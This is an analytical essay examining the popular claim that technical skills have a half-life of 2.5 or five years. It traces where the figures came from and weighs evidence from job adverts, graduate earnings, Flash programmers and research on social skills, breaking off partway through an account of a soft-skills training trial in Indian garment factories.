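Writers usually credit the idea that knowledge has a half-life to a 1962 book by the economist Fritz Machlup. The idea caught on quickly in engineering. In 1963, Time magazine reported that new engineering graduates had a half-life of about ten years "by one estimate", meaning that half of what they knew would be obsolete by 1973. A related claim, still repeated, is that the half-life of an engineering degree fell from 35 years in 1930 to about ten in 1960. If true, this would mean the steepest fall came before most workplaces had a computer.

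According to Bhayani's *Why Half Your Skills Expire Every Few Years*, Thomas Jones, president of the University of South Carolina, calculated in 1966 what a ten-year half-life would mean for engineers. An engineering degree took about 4,800 hours of work, so 2,400 hours' worth would be obsolete within a decade. Replacing it would take about five hours a week, or 9,600 hours over a forty-year career, equal to two more degrees. Jones's calculation spreads the loss evenly over the decade. Under a true ten-year half-life, engineers who kept their knowledge fully up to date would lose 6.7 per cent of it every year and would need more than six hours a week to replace it.

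These calculations took the ten years as given. In May 1969 Zelikoff, a professor at the Philadelphia College of Textiles and Science, tried to measure obsolescence by looking at how quickly course names changed in five engineering programmes, according to Daniel (2024) in *Let's not obsess about disappearing skills*. Robert Boynton, a management professor, took the results to mean that obsolescence among graduates was about 10 per cent a year at first. He wrote this in a letter to the journal that September, which is now in the archive of ATD, a training association. If the rate stayed at 10 per cent, the half-life would be 6.6 years.

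Course names are a poor guide to the value of knowledge. A department can rename a course without changing what it teaches. It can also make room for a newer subject by dropping one that engineers still use every day. The count also measures what universities taught, not what employers paid for.

In 1972 the psychologist Samuel Dubin extended the idea to competence, defining the half-life as the time after which professionals are roughly half as able to meet the demands of their work as when they graduated. Competence is harder to measure than course names, so researchers have tended to ask experts for estimates. Psychologists polled by Greg Neimeyer and colleagues gave half-lives for their own profession ranging from 3.3 to 19 years, depending on the specialty.

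The 2.5-year figure also comes from experts. Smerdon's *Lifelong Learning for Engineers* reported that "a decade ago" a group of experts had put the half-life of an engineer's technical skills at 7.5 years in mechanical engineering, 5 in electrical engineering and 2.5 in software engineering. The reference list in Hoschette's *The Engineer's Career Guide* (2010) dates the article to 1996, so the estimates are from about 1986. Smerdon did not name the experts or explain how they reached their numbers. He was writing for a committee of the National Academy of Engineering that wanted to persuade engineers to keep studying, and he added, without giving any data, that the numbers were "surely even smaller" by 1996.

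In 2010, Hoschette repeated the estimates for software and mechanical engineers, and drew a curve for an engineer whose knowledge has a half-life of five years. The curve shows 29 per cent of that knowledge remaining after ten years, but a five-year half-life would leave 25 per cent.

### How old figures became new findings

The estimate of a 2.5-year half-life for software engineers' skills is about 40 years old, but training companies still present it as a recent low. Docebo's *The half life of a career is short and getting shorter*, for example, cites research showing that the half-life of new technical skills "has dropped to as low as 2.5 years". If the estimate was right in 1986 and is right today, the half-life has not changed.

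IBM's version has a similar history. In the 2019 IBM report *The enterprise guide to closing the skills gap*, LaPrade, Mertens and colleagues wrote that the half-life of professional skills had once been 10 to 15 years but was now five, and was even shorter for technical skills. They cite only *Skill, re-skill and re-skill again* (2017), a World Economic Forum opinion column by Stephane Kasriel. Kasriel wrote "If the half-life of a job skill is about five years" without giving a source, and did not mention 10 to 15 years or a shorter half-life for technical skills.

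SHRM's *Employers need to broaden strategies to close skills gap*, a news article from an association of personnel managers, then presented the half-lives as findings from IBM's survey of more than 5,250 executives in 37 countries. IBM did survey executives, but it took the half-life from Kasriel's column. The article also cited critical thinking, collaboration and communication as examples of skills with a five-year half-life, but the IBM report did not.

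The 2.5-year figure reached IBM by another route. In *Skills Transformation For The 2021 Workplace*, a post on IBM's website, Malik wrote that "research suggests" a half-life of about five years for skills in general and two and a half for more technical ones, without naming the research. *Skills aren't soft or hard*, an article by Matthew Daniel in the trade magazine Chief Talent Officer, contains an almost identical sentence and does not name the research either. Daniel sorted skills into perishable, semi-durable and durable, with the boundaries at 2.5 and 7.5 years. Those are Smerdon's figures for software and mechanical engineers, so the numbers probably come from the same estimates.

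Daniel has since rejected the statistic, and the summary of a podcast interview, RedThread Research's *Debunking the Proposed Half-Life of a Skill* (2024), gives his verdict as "garbage". In 2024 he traced the idea to the 1969 count of course names and objected that people had turned a study of five engineering fields into a claim about all skills.

The five-year figure is older than Kasriel's column. Adobe (2020) traced it to a 2011 book on learning, and Lustig quotes it from John Seely Brown and Douglas Thomas, who wrote a book on learning. Adobe suggested that the half-life had already fallen further, because an estimated 35 per cent of the skills that jobs require had changed. Kasriel gives the same 35 per cent as a forecast for 2020.

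The World Economic Forum's *These are the most important skills you need to be successful* (2019) gives an even shorter average "lifespan" for a technical skill, roughly 18 months. The article quotes executives from companies that sell training, who benefit if people believe that skills expire quickly.

Writers who say the half-life has fallen also disagree about its starting value. Satell, Bhaduri and McLees, in *Help Your Employees Develop the Skills They Really Need*, put the half-life of a skill a generation ago at about 26 years, compared with IBM's 10 to 15. Measured from the 2.5-year figure for software engineers in 1986, a half-life of five years would be a doubling. The estimates also describe different things, since Smerdon meant the share of an engineer's knowledge that becomes obsolete and Kasriel meant the value of a skill.

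### What earnings show

Rosen tried to estimate how fast workers lose knowledge, using the 1959 earnings of white American men who had finished high school or college. In his model, people keep learning at work for as long as it is financially worthwhile, then stop some time before they retire. After that, new learning no longer offsets the loss of knowledge, so the pay of the oldest workers should show how fast it happens. But the sample had fewer than 20 college graduates at each age above 60, too few to measure the decline.

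The earnings of younger men are consistent with many different rates of knowledge loss, because someone who learns and loses knowledge quickly can have the same earnings history as someone who does both slowly. Rosen could therefore give only tentative lower limits for the combined loss from obsolescence and ageing, of about 10 per cent a year for college graduates and 15 per cent for high school graduates. These limits correspond to half-lives of at most 6.6 and 4.3 years. He called these half-lives "implausibly small" and warned that poor data or his assumptions about how people learn could have biased them.

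Rosen's figures are a poor baseline for arguing that the half-life of skills has shortened. Taken at face value, they imply that ordinary workers' knowledge already had a half-life of about five years in 1959. The less educated group also had the shorter half-life, though Rosen noted that the two groups might lose knowledge at the same rate if graduates were better at using what they knew to learn more.

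Deming and Noray cite later work by Yoram Weiss and Lee Lillard, who compared scientists with similar experience and found that earnings grew faster for those trained more recently. They also cite a 1995 study in which Shoshana Neuman and Weiss inferred obsolescence from how pay changes over a career in high-tech fields. Such comparisons can show that newer training is worth more than older training, but researchers would have to repeat the same estimate for similar workers in different decades to show that the half-life is shortening.

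Estimates based on pay can also miss obsolescence entirely. John Horton and colleagues studied what happened after Apple announced that it would stop supporting Adobe Flash. Demand for Flash skills collapsed, but the programmers' wages did not suffer, because they quickly learned other tools. An estimate based on their wages would have shown almost no loss, even though their Flash skills had become nearly worthless.

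Citations avoid this problem because researchers can see directly when people stop using published work. In 1982 McDowell found that citations to older work declined faster in physics and chemistry than in history and English. daltyboy11, in *The rate of obsolescence of knowledge in Software Engineering*, quotes half-lives from a 1982 paper, probably this one, of four years for a physicist's knowledge and more than 25 for an English professor's. But physicists stop citing a result once it is in every textbook, which is often when it is most useful. Citations measure how fast a field's researchers turn to newer work, which can happen without making their training worthless.

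In Deming and Noray's model, as in the half-life formula, a worker's accumulated skill shrinks by a constant share each year. This share equals the share of tasks in that career that are new. Deming and Noray do not estimate it, and they use their rate of skill change to rank careers from slow to fast. Their study therefore gives no half-life for technical skills, although people sometimes cite it as if it did.

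### Newspaper advertisements, 1973 to 1998

To find out whether technical work had changed as quickly in earlier decades, Deming and Noray used the text of job advertisements printed in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe* between 1940 and 2000, which Enghin Atalay and colleagues had collected. Atalay's team had used software to match each job title to a modern occupation and to sort the wording into skill and task categories that economists already used.

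Deming and Noray calculated a version of their rate of skill change for five-year periods from 1973–1978 through 1993–1998. They averaged each start and end point over three years to smooth fluctuations, then compared STEM occupations with all others.

In STEM occupations, the rate of skill change more than doubled between 1973–1978 and 1978–1983, rose again in 1983–1988, then fell during the 1990s. In other occupations it stayed roughly constant. The timing fits the spread of computers at work, since IBM introduced its personal computer in 1981. The relative pay of young technical workers rose and fell over roughly the same periods, so the pattern is less likely to come only from the wording of newspaper job advertisements.

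Technical requirements changed faster in the 1980s than in either the late 1970s or the 1990s, which is the best evidence against a steady acceleration. Someone who compared only the 1970s with the 1980s would have wrongly expected the change to keep speeding up. The experts whom Smerdon quoted made their estimates around 1986, close to the peak in the rate of change.

The series cannot show whether requirements changed faster after 2007 than in the 1980s, because Deming and Noray rescaled the newspaper series so that its average for 1968 to 1998 equals the online average for 2007 to 2019. They did so because the newspaper data sort skills into existing categories and measure change over five-year periods, while the online data distinguish about 15,000 separate skills and measure change over twelve years.

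Comparing occupations within each period is more informative. Requirements changed faster in STEM jobs than in others during the 1980s and again between 2007 and 2019, but not in the late 1970s or the 1990s. Technical work therefore seems to go through periods of fast change. There are no figures for 2000 to 2007, and three newspapers from New York and Boston may not represent technical hiring in the rest of the country.

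### Could the half-life be as short as 2.5 years?

The online advertisements allow a rough check. About 16 per cent of the computing and mathematics advertisements in 2007 listed a skill that had become obsolete by 2019. Suppose, for the sake of scale, that this meant 16 per cent of skills had lost all their value in 12 years and the rest had lost none. The half-life would be

12 × ln 2 / −ln(1 − 0.16) ≈ 48 years

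This is not a real estimate, because the 16 per cent is a share of advertisements rather than skills. If each affected advertisement had only one obsolete skill among the average of nine, less than 2 per cent of the listed skills would have become obsolete, and the same formula would give a half-life of more than 400 years. Other errors make the half-life look too long. Deming and Noray counted a skill as old only if it had vanished or become at most a fifth as common, so they did not count a skill that lost half its demand. A skill can also stay in advertisements while employers pay less for it.

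The figure is still evidence against a half-life of 2.5 years. If the number of advertisements asking for a skill falls in line with its value, a 2.5-year half-life would leave only about 4 per cent of the original demand after 12 years, far below a fifth. If every technical skill declined at that rate, almost every computing advertisement from 2007 would contain an obsolete skill, but only about one in six did.

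Deming and Noray may have applied their threshold to the number of mentions, in which case a skill had to fall to a twentieth of its earlier share to count as old. The conclusion would still hold, because 4 per cent is below a twentieth. The case against a five-year half-life is weaker, because it depends on which version of the threshold they used. A five-year half-life leaves 19 per cent, which is just under a fifth but well above a twentieth.

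The job advertisements are hard to reconcile with the popular claim that technical skills typically have a half-life of 2.5 years. Some skills do disappear that fast, and Flash may have been one.

### Has change sped up recently?

Recent studies seem to show faster change partly because they cover shorter periods. A skill might appear in 10 per cent of advertisements in some years and 14 per cent in others, with no trend. Surveys from a low year and a high year would then show a change of four percentage points whether they were three years apart or twelve, but the yearly rate would be four times as high over the shorter period. Deming and Noray's comparison spans 12 years, while the newer British, European and Lightcast studies cover three to six, so the newer studies will tend to show higher yearly rates even if nothing has sped up.

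Among modern counts, Lightcast's figure comes closest to the popular claim. It found that nearly a third of the skills in an average job changed between 2021 and 2024. If all of that turnover were permanent loss, the half-life would be a little over five years. But some of it must be noise, and some of the skills that disappeared may be ones that employers now take for granted.

The International Monetary Fund's count of new skills cannot show whether the half-life of technical skills is getting shorter either. Jaumotte and colleagues defined a skill as new if it hardly appeared in job advertisements from 2010 and 2011. Demand for these skills therefore started close to zero and would have grown even if skills had changed at a constant pace.

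Counts of new skills also do not measure a half-life, which depends only on what workers lose. Deming and Noray report that the share of STEM job advertisements asking for machine learning or artificial intelligence rose from 3.9 to 20.4 per cent between 2007 and 2019. Many people who learned these methods kept using the statistics and programming they already knew. As Rosen noted in 1975, a discovery can add to existing knowledge without displacing any of it.

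Forecasts do not show a clear acceleration. According to Kasriel's column, 35 per cent of skills would change by 2020. Pearson's *Shaping Enterprise Workforce 2030* credits IBM with a forecast that 39 per cent of existing skill sets will be "transformed or outdated" by 2030. The two figures are close, and both include skills that change without losing their value.

None of this rules out a faster pace today. Deming and Noray's data end in 2019, before most workplaces had generative AI, so they would not show a new wave of change like that of the 1980s. A fair test would use one source of job advertisements and one list of skills, and compare periods of equal length, such as 2013 to 2019 and 2019 to 2025. It would also count lost skills separately from new ones, and check whether the skills that vanished from advertisements no longer raised workers' pay.

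## What does the ageing of technical skills do to careers and earnings?

Job advertisements show which skills employers have stopped asking for, but not what people with those skills lose as a result. To find out, Deming and Noray modelled careers in which workers learn on the job while their existing skills become obsolete, then compared the earnings of graduates of different ages. Graduates in technical subjects start out earning much more than other graduates, and their lead shrinks with age but does not disappear. Obsolescence probably explains some of the decline, but other explanations fit much of the same evidence.

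### Learning against obsolescence

In the model, a worker's earnings in year t of a career are

earnings = w × (H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − d)^(t − 1)

H is the skill the worker brings from college, and a is the amount the worker learns each year, which is larger for fast learners. Each year a share d of the career's tasks is new, and the worker's skill loses value at that rate. The career pays w for each unit of skill.

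Suppose that H is 10 and a is 1 in two careers. The first pays 30 per cent more per unit of skill, but 5 per cent of skill becomes obsolete each year, compared with 2 per cent in the second.

| Year of career | Fast-changing career | Slow-changing career | Lead of the fast-changing career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 10.0 | +30% |
| 6 | 15.1 | 13.6 | +11% |
| 11 | 15.6 | 16.3 | −5% |
| 21 | 14.0 | 20.0 | −30% |

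The age-earnings profile (average earnings at each age) is flatter in the fast-changing career than in the other. Workers learn equally fast in both, so the difference in earnings growth comes entirely from skills becoming obsolete.

The formula's discounting is severe, because it applies as heavily to what a worker learned last year as to what the worker learned in college. If each year's learning began to lose value only in the following year, the fast-changing career would still be about 5 per cent ahead in year 11, and the other career would not overtake it until year 15. This difference in timing does not undermine Deming and Noray's test, because they use the model to predict the direction of change rather than its speed.

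They also predict that fast learners will leave fast-changing careers first, because what they learn accumulates more where tasks stay the same. In the example above, however, learning speed doesn't affect when the slow-changing career overtakes the fast-changing one. The worker has the same skill in both, so a cancels out of the comparison. Learning speed would matter only if the worker's degree gave a head start in the fast-changing career.

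Suppose instead that both careers pay the same per unit of skill, but a computer science graduate begins with 13 units in computing and 10 in the slower career. A fast learner (a = 2) would earn more by switching from year 6, and a slow learner (a = 0.5) from year 8. Fast learners soon learn enough that the head start from college hardly matters. This assumes that people who switch keep everything they learned at work, though Deming and Noray say the prediction also holds if they keep only part of it.

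A head start also shrinks in percentage terms when no skills become obsolete. With d at zero in both careers and a at 1, the computing graduate leads by 13 to 10 in the first year and by 23 to 20 in the eleventh. The lead falls from 30 to 15 per cent because both graduates have learned more. A shrinking pay advantage for technical graduates therefore does not prove that their skills have become obsolete.

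### Earnings by subject and age

Deming and Noray used the American Community Survey for 2009 to 2017 to compare the annual earnings of graduates aged 23 to 50, controlling for sex, race, citizenship, military service and graduate study. Early in their careers, people with degrees in computer science or engineering earned about 45 per cent more than graduates in other subjects. By age 50 the difference had fallen to 33 per cent. For business graduates it fell from 38 to 20 per cent, while the relative earnings of social, life and physical science graduates rose with age.

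Deming's online appendix gives average earnings in 2016 dollars, without those controls:

| Age | Computer science and engineering | Business | Life and physical sciences | Social sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $56,000 | $46,100 | $37,100 | $43,300 |
| 30 | $74,100 | $63,800 | $60,000 | $64,500 |
| 40 | $105,700 | $88,300 | $109,100 | $99,600 |
| 50 | $115,900 | $96,800 | $119,000 | $108,700 |

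The average earnings of computer science and engineering graduates roughly double between the ages of 25 and 50, but other graduates' earnings grow faster. Social science graduates earn 23 per cent less than these technical graduates at 25 but only 6 per cent less at 40. Life and physical science graduates overtake the technical graduates at about 36, partly because many of them go to graduate school.

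Someone who earned the technical average at every age from 23 to 50 would still make about $213,000 (9 per cent) more in total than someone who earned the social science average. Almost half of that difference would come by age 30.

To link these patterns to skill change, Deming and Noray gave each subject a rate of skill change, based on the jobs its graduates held at ages 23 to 26. Computer science scored 4.06, history 2.69 and education 1.84. Graduates of subjects with a rate one standard deviation higher earned about 30 per cent more at age 24 and 20 per cent more at 50. Without education graduates, this advantage fell much more steeply, from 52 to 16 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of education graduates become teachers, whose pay follows fixed scales, so their earnings are a weak guide to whether their skills are losing value.

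The decline was almost the same when Deming and Noray also left out computer science, engineering and health. So fast-changing subjects lose some of their advantage even outside computing, as the model predicts.

### Leaving for management

Computer science and engineering graduates also leave technical work as they get older. The share working in computing and engineering falls from 59 per cent at age 26 to 41 per cent at 50. Management jobs outside technical fields account for almost all of the difference, and business graduates move into management too. Deming and Noray count managers of engineers and of computer systems as technical workers, so these figures understate how many move from technical work to supervising others.

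In the model, people leave technical jobs because their skills are becoming obsolete, but ordinary promotion into management would produce the same pattern. Skills in management also change about as fast as in engineering. In Deming's appendix, the rate of skill change is 3.88 for financial managers, 3.54 for general managers and 3.77 for engineers. The average in computing is 4.80, so people who leave it for management see a larger drop. Across all the jobs that computer science and engineering graduates hold, the rate of skill change falls by only about 0.2 standard deviations between ages 26 and 50.

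Deming and Noray then separated the effect of a technical degree from that of a technical job. Among people with other degrees, those in technical jobs started out earning nearly 40 per cent more than those in other jobs, but their lead fell to 20 per cent within a decade. Computer science and engineering graduates in non-technical jobs increased their earnings lead with age. They conclude that the decline is a feature of technical jobs rather than technical degrees.

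This fits obsolescence, but promotion could also produce it. If employers promote their best engineers out of engineering, those still doing it at 45 will be a less able group than those who started, and their average pay will lag even if no individual has lost anything. Comparing workers by degree avoids this problem because it counts graduates wherever they work, and it also shows a decline. A head start from college could explain that decline, but it is a poor explanation for the decline among technical workers who studied something else. Obsolescence could explain both results, while neither promotion nor a head start does so on its own.

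### Do the fastest learners leave first?

Deming and Noray tested this prediction with the two youth surveys, using AFQT scores as a measure of how fast people learn. At 23, graduates who scored one standard deviation above average were 4.9 percentage points more likely than average scorers to have a technical job. By 34, the difference was 1.6 points. Deming and Noray also report that the difference disappeared by age 40, but they got that figure by extending a straight line, because the sample stops at 34.

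A second set of estimates, which separates STEM graduates from others, supports the prediction less clearly. Among STEM graduates, scoring one standard deviation higher was associated with a chance of technical work about 14 percentage points higher at 23 and about 10 points higher at 34. High-scoring STEM graduates therefore kept most of their advantage in getting or keeping technical work into their mid-thirties. High scorers drifted away from technical jobs at about the same rate whether or not they had a STEM degree.

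Deming and Noray report that by age 34 a STEM degree no longer gives high-scoring graduates a pay advantage. Their calculation appears to omit one estimated term, the change with age in the return to the degree itself. With that term included, the advantage falls from about 17 per cent at age 23 to 8 per cent at 34. The estimate of the omitted term is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so it is unclear from the data whether the advantage halves or disappears.

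Unlike the American Community Survey, the youth surveys follow the same people as they age. For STEM graduates with average test scores, the same estimates imply that the pay advantage grew from about 8 per cent at age 23 to 18 per cent at 34. The estimates are imprecise, and STEM here includes biology, chemistry and physics, whose graduates tend to catch up late, so this does not directly contradict the main result. But it means the main evidence for a shrinking advantage comes from comparing different people.

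### Young technical workers since the 1970s

If skill obsolescence slows pay growth in technical careers, young technical workers should do best when skills are changing fastest. Deming and Noray tested this with the Current Population Survey, a regular US household survey. They compared the earnings of technical workers aged 23 to 26 with those of technical workers aged 27 to 50, after allowing for the usual effect of age on pay.

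This extra premium was close to zero in 1974 to 1978. It rose to 18 per cent in the next five years and 24 per cent in the mid-1980s, then fell to 16 per cent in 1989 to 1993 and 8 per cent in 1994 to 1998. The rate of skill change in newspaper job advertisements rose and fell at roughly the same times. Young workers in other occupations showed no similar pattern.

Older technical workers' pay did not visibly fall in the 1980s. Technical occupations paid about 24 per cent more than others overall, and this premium changed little between 1974 and 2019. New technology seems to have raised the pay of young people who knew it rather than lowered the pay of their older colleagues.

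A hiring boom could have had the same effect, because firms that need more programmers quickly may have to offer new graduates higher pay. The premium was also very high from 1999 to 2003, around the technology boom, but Deming and Noray have no measure of skill change for those years. They can compare the two series in only five periods, which makes it hard to separate the effect of fast-changing skills from that of strong demand for technical workers.

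### How solid is the decline?

The steepest estimate comes from an early draft, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, in which Deming and Noray (2018) reported that computer science and engineering graduates lost more than half of their early pay advantage within about ten years of starting work. The published article does not repeat this estimate. A fall from 45 to 33 per cent means that these graduates lose about a quarter of their advantage over some 25 years. Business graduates lose nearly half of theirs.

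The published figures compare people of different ages at roughly the same time. Someone who was 50 in the survey typically graduated in the 1980s, while someone who was 24 had just left college. If employers have come to value computing degrees more highly, or if the courses have improved, recent graduates will have a larger advantage over their own generation than older graduates ever had. The advantage would then appear to decline with age even if it stayed constant for every graduate. It was also difficult to separate age from year of graduation in Rosen's model of obsolescence.

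Deming and Noray address this with data from other years. A survey of college graduates from 1993 to 2017 shows a similar decline for computer science and engineering degrees. Technical jobs also pay relatively more to younger workers in the Current Population Survey, which goes back to the 1970s. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from a single unusual generation, although these comparisons do not follow one group of technical graduates through to age 50.

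The comparison could also be misleading because it leaves out people who are still studying. If the most promising history graduates are in law school at 25, comparing technical graduates with the history graduates who have jobs will overstate the technical graduates' advantage. Deming and Noray filled in earnings for people who were studying, out of work or working part-time, using assumptions that worked against their result. They gave the missing technical and business graduates earnings at the 25th percentile for similar people, and missing graduates from other fields earnings at the 90th. The decline for computer science and engineering remained, but the business result was sensitive to these assumptions.

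Differences in ability do not seem to explain the technical premium. In the youth surveys, controlling for test scores, social skills and noncognitive skills reduced the return to a computing or engineering degree only slightly, from 20.3 to 19.7 log points. The premium still declined with age when Deming and Noray left out immigrants or looked only at men.

These checks do not address promotion. Deming and Noray acknowledge that their model leaves out differences in career ladders and training, which "surely also contribute" to the patterns. Some occupations may offer more opportunities for promotion than others, and the study does not estimate how much of the flatter profile this explains. Its data also end before generative AI, which may have changed the prospects of young technical workers since 2022.

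### What happened to Flash programmers?

In *The Death of a Technical Skill*, Horton and Tambe (2020) examined obsolescence more directly by following one skill as it disappeared. They studied freelance programmers on an online labour market after April 2010, when Steve Jobs announced that Apple's iPhones and iPads would not support Adobe Flash. Between 2010 and 2015, the number of Flash jobs posted fell by more than 80 per cent, but the hourly wage for Flash work hardly changed and employers did not receive more applications per job.

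Flash programmers' wages held up because their number fell along with demand. Newcomers chose other tools, and many existing Flash programmers began applying for different work while Flash jobs were still plentiful.

Horton and Tambe explain this with a model in which part of the reward for a job is what the worker learns from it. Suppose a beginner produces a share y of what an experienced worker does, and values next year's pay at β times this year's. If a skill will be worthless next year, a beginner will work in it only if

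wage in the dying skill / wage elsewhere = 1 + β(1 − y) / y

With y at 0.8 and β at 0.9, beginners would need about 22 per cent more pay to accept work in the dying skill. If demand falls only moderately, employers need some beginners and have to pay this premium, so wages rise. If demand collapses, employers need only people who already have the skill, and the wage can fall to 80 per cent of the wage elsewhere before those people leave. The result for Flash lies between these cases, since wages stayed flat and hours fell.

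Horton and Tambe compared about 1,400 programmers who had used Flash with a similar number who had comparable pay and experience but had not used it. The Flash group's average hourly wage did not fall, but they worked about 10 per cent fewer hours. For someone who had worked only in Flash, the estimated loss was about 20 per cent, and it showed no sign of shrinking over the following two years. The stable wages are less surprising given that the average member of the group had spent only a quarter of their hours on Flash.

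Much of what these programmers knew was still useful. Additional Flash experience raised their pay for non-Flash work about two-thirds as much as additional non-Flash experience did. Those who also knew HTML5, which replaced many uses of Flash, increased their hours, while those who mostly knew other Adobe products worked fewer hours.

The effects also differed by age. Horton and Tambe divided the programmers into thirds by how long ago they had left school. The oldest third lost both wages and hours, while the youngest, if anything, gained. Younger programmers also asked for more money for Flash projects than for other projects, as the model predicts for people with many working years ahead of them. The oldest group asked for similar amounts for both. The published version of *The Death of a Technical Skill* (2025) concludes that a declining technology is left with fewer, older workers.

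Flash programmers were unusually well placed to adapt because they did short projects for many clients, employers risked little by trying someone new, and there were many similar tools to learn. Horton and Tambe caution that workers in other fields may have fewer options. A specialist with one long-term employer might find it harder to get paid practice in a new skill.

### Why older specialists may lose more

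Economists had already suggested that technological change would hurt older workers most. *The Economics of Has-beens* (MacDonald and Weisbach, 2004) models an occupation in which older workers don't find it worthwhile to learn new technology. Their experience protects them somewhat, but younger workers using the latest tools can take much of the market. In extreme cases, average pay within an occupation falls with age.

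MacDonald and Weisbach use the example of architecture, where young architects adopted computer-aided design and older ones often did not. They rely on anecdotes and "some data" here, so the example illustrates their model more than it tests it. Deming and Noray found nothing as severe among technical graduates, whose average pay kept rising into their forties.

Specialisation may matter as much as age. *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline* (Ek, 2025) found that workers with a broad range of skills were more likely to leave declining routine occupations. Their wages later grew about as fast as those of comparable workers who had started in nonroutine jobs. Workers whose skills suited only routine work mostly stayed, and their wages grew more slowly.

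Workers who stay with an ageing technology can earn good wages even as the number of jobs shrinks, provided enough other workers leave, at least until the last firms switch. *From Mainframes to Machine Learning* (Agrawal, Kim and Tambe, 2026) found that skill shortages are common when a technology is new, become rarer as it spreads, and return when it is old but firms still depend on it. This helps to explain why the pay of Flash programmers did not collapse.

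Wages don't show the full effect of skill obsolescence, because some people stop working. Maas (2021), summarising research on the United States from 1984 to 2017, reports that older workers with limited computer skills were more likely to retire as computers spread through workplaces. The difference began to shrink after 2000 and had disappeared by the mid-2010s.

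## Do social skills last longer than technical ones, and can adults learn them?

Technical graduates start out with a large pay advantage that shrinks as they get older, so advisers often tell people to develop social skills instead. This advice depends on social skills keeping their value and on adults being able to learn them. These two assumptions are in some tension, because if a skill hardly changes over a working life, workers will not lose it, but a course is unlikely to improve it much.

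### Durable demand and durable skill

Employers' demand for social skills has lasted so far, and US employers asked for them in job advertisements more often in 2019 than in 2007. But a worker's social skills can lose value even while employers keep asking for them, because the worker may get out of practice or the work may change. For example, an engineer who moves into management may learn to run a team that shares an office and later have to run one spread over three countries. Employers would advertise for leadership skills in both cases.

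Souto-Maior and Stevens (2026), in *Bending the Heckman Curve*, argue that core social skills, such as listening and persuading, have changed little as people moved from meeting in person to telephone and video calls. This is a plausible assumption in their mathematical model, but they do not test it.

German evidence shows that growing demand for social skills in an occupation does not protect everyone already working in it. Lipowski, Salomons and Zierahn (2025) collected five decades of legally binding curricula for German vocational training. Updated curricula added digital and social skills and cut routine tasks, and workers who trained under them earned more than those with outdated skills. The wages of older workers in the same occupations fell. Because the updates added both kinds of skill, these workers may have lost out because of the digital content rather than the social content.

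Schultheiss and Backes-Gellner (2022), in *Different Degrees of Skill Obsolescence across Hard and Soft Skills*, looked for signs of obsolescence by examining which workers benefit from training. Software picked out the words in 90,700 Swiss job advertisements that described hard skills, such as knowing the programming language Java, and soft skills, such as being a team player. Hard skills made up 72 per cent of these words in information technology and 41 per cent in hospitality. The researchers then linked the occupations to surveys from 2011 and 2016, in which people aged 30 to 64 reported their jobs, pay and any courses they had taken in the past year.

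In the hardest occupations, about 97 per cent of people with recent training had a job, compared with 93 per cent of those without it. In the softer occupations, training made no clear difference to employment. The pay gap was larger in the softest occupations, where people with recent training earned about 17 per cent more than others, compared with about 7 per cent more in the hardest.

Schultheiss and Backes-Gellner conclude that workers with hard skills need training to replace obsolete skills, while workers with soft skills can add to the skills they already have. Some survey answers fit this. Trainees in occupations that rely more on hard skills more often said they were training because of technological change, and those in occupations that rely more on soft skills more often mentioned promotion as a benefit.

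But the researchers did not measure how fast either kind of skill loses value. They relied on earlier studies, including Deming and Noray's, for the difference between the two rates. Those studies infer the difference from how pay changes with age, so they cannot rule out that promotions explain the pay changes.

The wage differences are also too large to be mainly an effect of the courses. In an average occupation, people with recent training earned about 11 per cent more, roughly the return to a year of schooling, though they had typically taken only two or three courses of about 25 hours each. Employers paid for most of the training and may have picked staff who were already doing well. The employment difference could also arise partly because people without a job cannot go on an employer's course. Schultheiss and Backes-Gellner found similar patterns with a stricter comparison group,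 but the training was not randomly assigned.

### Do people lose social skills they do not use?

A skill can also fade from disuse, even if employers value it as much as ever. Lise and Postel-Vinay (2017), in *Multidimensional Skills, Sorting, and Human Capital Accumulation*, estimated how quickly this happens from the job histories in NLSY79. They scored each person's cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills at the start of working life, and used O*NET to score how much of each a job required. In their model, a worker's skill moves towards what the job demands:

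monthly change in skill = γ × (skill the job requires − skill the worker has)

The rate γ can differ between learning and losing a skill, and the half-life of the gap is ln 2 / γ months. Nobody retested the workers, so the researchers had to infer γ from the jobs people took. Suppose two people start out equally skilled and one spends five years in manual work. If that person then takes jobs with higher manual demands than the other can accept, then in the model, the difference comes from manual skill gained at work.

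| Skill | Years to close half the gap when a job demands more | Years to lose half the excess when a job demands less |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Cognitive | 7.5 | 16.6 |
| Interpersonal | 55.8 | More than 99,000 |

Lise and Postel-Vinay conclude that interpersonal skills are essentially fixed over a working life. Taken literally, this supports the usual claim that social skills last but undermines the claim that people can improve them on the job.

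The estimates are much less certain than they appear in the table. The monthly learning rate for interpersonal skills is 0.001, with a standard error of 0.006, so the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.013. At that rate, people would close half the gap in four and a half years, faster than the estimate for cognitive skills. The 95 per cent interval for the rate of loss includes a half-life as short as about 15 years. The data are compatible with interpersonal skills being fixed, but also with people learning and losing them about as fast as cognitive skills.

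The researchers also note that others call what the study measured noncognitive skills or personality traits. Someone's temperament may stay the same while they learn to run a meeting or handle a complaint. These figures come from a 2017 draft, and Lise and Postel-Vinay published a revised version in 2020.

Evidence from Greek schools suggests that people lose skill when they stop doing work that involves dealing with others. Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis (2022), in *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience*, measured teachers' skill by their pupils' results rather than inferring it from wages. The Greek system for assigning teachers to posts left some waiting longer than others for reasons close to chance. Each additional year without formal employment lowered a teacher's later pupils' test scores by 0.05 standard deviations. Skill depreciated by an estimated 4.3 per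 cent a year, a rate that would halve it in about 16 years. Teaching requires subject knowledge as well as social skill, and the estimate does not separate them.

### Teaching social skills in Indian garment factories

Randomised trials give better evidence on whether adults can learn these skills, because chance decides who gets the training. *Returns to On-the-job Soft Skills Training* (Adhvaryu, Kala and Nyshadham, 2021) reports a trial in five Bengaluru factories owned by India's largest exporter of ready-made clothes. The factories had 112 production lines of 50 to 70 people, each of whom sewed one part of a garment. The researchers drew 80 of the lines by lottery, and then drew 1,087 women on those lines for training from the 2,703 who had signed up.

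The course took 80 hours over about a year. Each week the women gave an hour of their own time and the firm gave an hour of working time. The main subjects were communication, solving problems and managing time and stress, with shorter units on money, legal rights and health. In the last month, the women planned an imaginary clothing order as a team.

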